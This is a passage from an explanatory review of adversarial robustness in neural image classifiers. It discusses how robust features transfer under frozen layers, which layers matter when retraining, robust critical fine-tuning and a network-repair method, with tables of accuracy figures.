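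When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the final linear layer and the normalisation block before it, robust accuracy rose slightly, although the retraining used no adversarial images. As they retrained more blocks, robust accuracy suddenly dropped. They conclude that a network's robustness comes mainly from robust features deep in the network. The drop supports this, because the additional blocks had the same kind of training as the final layer, which they had replaced without harm.

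If the features are what matters, they should also give some robustness to a different task. Shafahi and colleagues froze the features of adversarially trained networks and trained only a new last layer, on unaltered images of another dataset. The attack, PGD with 20 steps, went through both the frozen layers and the new one. The last column gives the accuracy of a network with adversarial training on the new task itself:

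| Frozen features from | New task | Unaltered images | Under attack | Adversarially trained on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.05% | 17.70% | 45.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 41.59% | 11.63% | 22.76% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 88.33% | 22.66% | 53.11% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 68.88% | 15.21% | 29.54% |

(The budget was 8/255 in the first two rows and 5/255 in the ImageNet rows, so one shouldn't compare robust accuracy between the two pairs.)

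When the frozen features came from a network without adversarial training, accuracy under attack was at most 0.05% on all four tasks. The new classifier therefore needs adversarially trained features to have any real robustness. Even with them, it reaches only about 40% to 50% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training on the new task gives. This partial transfer is expected from Nern and colleagues' bounds on feature movement, because both the movement and the margin depend on the images and the new weights.

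The features also seem to be more robust for the classes they were trained on. Shafahi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into two halves of 50 classes, trained a network adversarially on one half, then froze its features and trained a new last layer for each half. Robust accuracy was 25.16% on the classes used to train the features and 15.86% on the others. They compare the average, 20.51%, with the 22.76% of a network trained adversarially on all 100 classes. This comparison favors the frozen features, because each new layer had to choose among only 50 classes.

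A network can also lose its robust features during fine-tuning. When Shafahi and colleagues continued training all the layers on unaltered images of the new task, the network did not always stay robust, and they had to add a method that limits changes to its earlier features. Freezing the features is therefore safer for robustness than letting ordinary training change them.

Their attacks were weaker than AutoAttack, so the figures for the robust features are probably a little too high. This hardly affects the contrast with ordinary features, whose figures had already fallen to about zero.

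### Changing one layer at a time

These experiments replaced the end of the network, but Siddiqui and Breuel also retrained the beginning. On CIFAR-10, retraining only the first two modules of an adversarially trained network in the ordinary way removed its robustness but barely changed its accuracy on unaltered images. This is close to the ideal experiment for the causal reading. The first two modules matter a great deal for robustness, far more than their effect on ordinary accuracy would suggest.

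This doesn't mean that robustness is located in those two modules. If they turn an allowed change to the image into a large change in the features, the frozen later layers may be unable to correct it, however robust they were before. In the experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, the early blocks stayed frozen, but robustness disappeared as ordinary training replaced more of the later ones. Robust early layers therefore seem necessary but not sufficient for robustness on CIFAR-10.

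The pattern also changes with the dataset. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, Siddiqui and Breuel found that later modules became more important. They suggest this is partly because most of the network's parameters are in the later modules, so the first few are too small to provide robustness on their own. A rule about early layers based on CIFAR-10 experiments may therefore fail on a larger network.

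Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, changed one layer at a time throughout the network. They define a layer's robust criticality as the largest rise in the adversarial loss that a limited change to its weights can cause:

$$\max_{\|\Delta\theta_i\|\,\leq\,0.1\,\|\theta_i\|}\; R(\theta+\Delta\theta_i) - R(\theta).$$

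Here θ_i is the weights of layer i, and R is the average loss under the worst allowed changes to the images. If a layer's weights form a vector of length 20, the change to them can be up to 2 long. Because the limit is proportional to the length of the weights, a layer's score doesn't depend on whether its weights are stored at a large or small scale, which avoids one of the problems with feature budgets.

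By definition, no change within the limit can raise the adversarial loss by more than the layer's score. But searching for the worst weights and the worst images together takes too long, so Zhu and colleagues make adversarial images for the original network once and keep them fixed while they search for harmful weights. New weights can create new adversarial images that this search leaves out, so the computed score may be too low and doesn't guarantee a maximum increase in the loss.

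They used the scores to choose a layer for fine-tuning. After adversarial training, they froze every layer except the one with the lowest score and trained that layer on unaltered images. They then mixed the layer's old and new weights to find the best compromise between ordinary and robust accuracy. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning improved accuracy on new, unaltered images whichever layer they chose, but the network kept its robustness only when they chose the layer with the lowest score, a convolution in the second of the network's four stages. Mixing in a small share of that layer's new weights raised robust accuracy by about 0.3 points. Fine-tuning a convolution in the last stage, which had a high score, gave the worst trade-off.

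This is useful evidence because fine-tuning any of the layers improved ordinary accuracy, while the effect on robustness depended on the layer. It also conflicts a little with the view that only the early layers matter, since fine-tuning a layer near the end hurt robustness most. Layer size may be part of the explanation here too. In a standard ResNet-18, that last-stage convolution has about 2.4 million weights and the harmless one about 150,000, so fine-tuning the larger layer could change the network's behaviour in many more ways.

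*DeepProv* (2025) describes a method for repairing trained networks by changing how they process adversarial inputs. Repairing a single layer raised accuracy on adversarial inputs by about 55 points on average and achieved about 85% of the improvement from repairing all the layers. Repairing early layers gave the largest gains. The largest was 77 points, from repairing the first layer of Ember-DNN, which classifies malware rather than images. That repair also lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by four points.

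Without a new attack on the repaired network, the 77-point gain measures only how well the repair handles known adversarial inputs, which is much easier than making the network robust. Gains this large would be remarkable if they also held against an attacker who knew about the repair.
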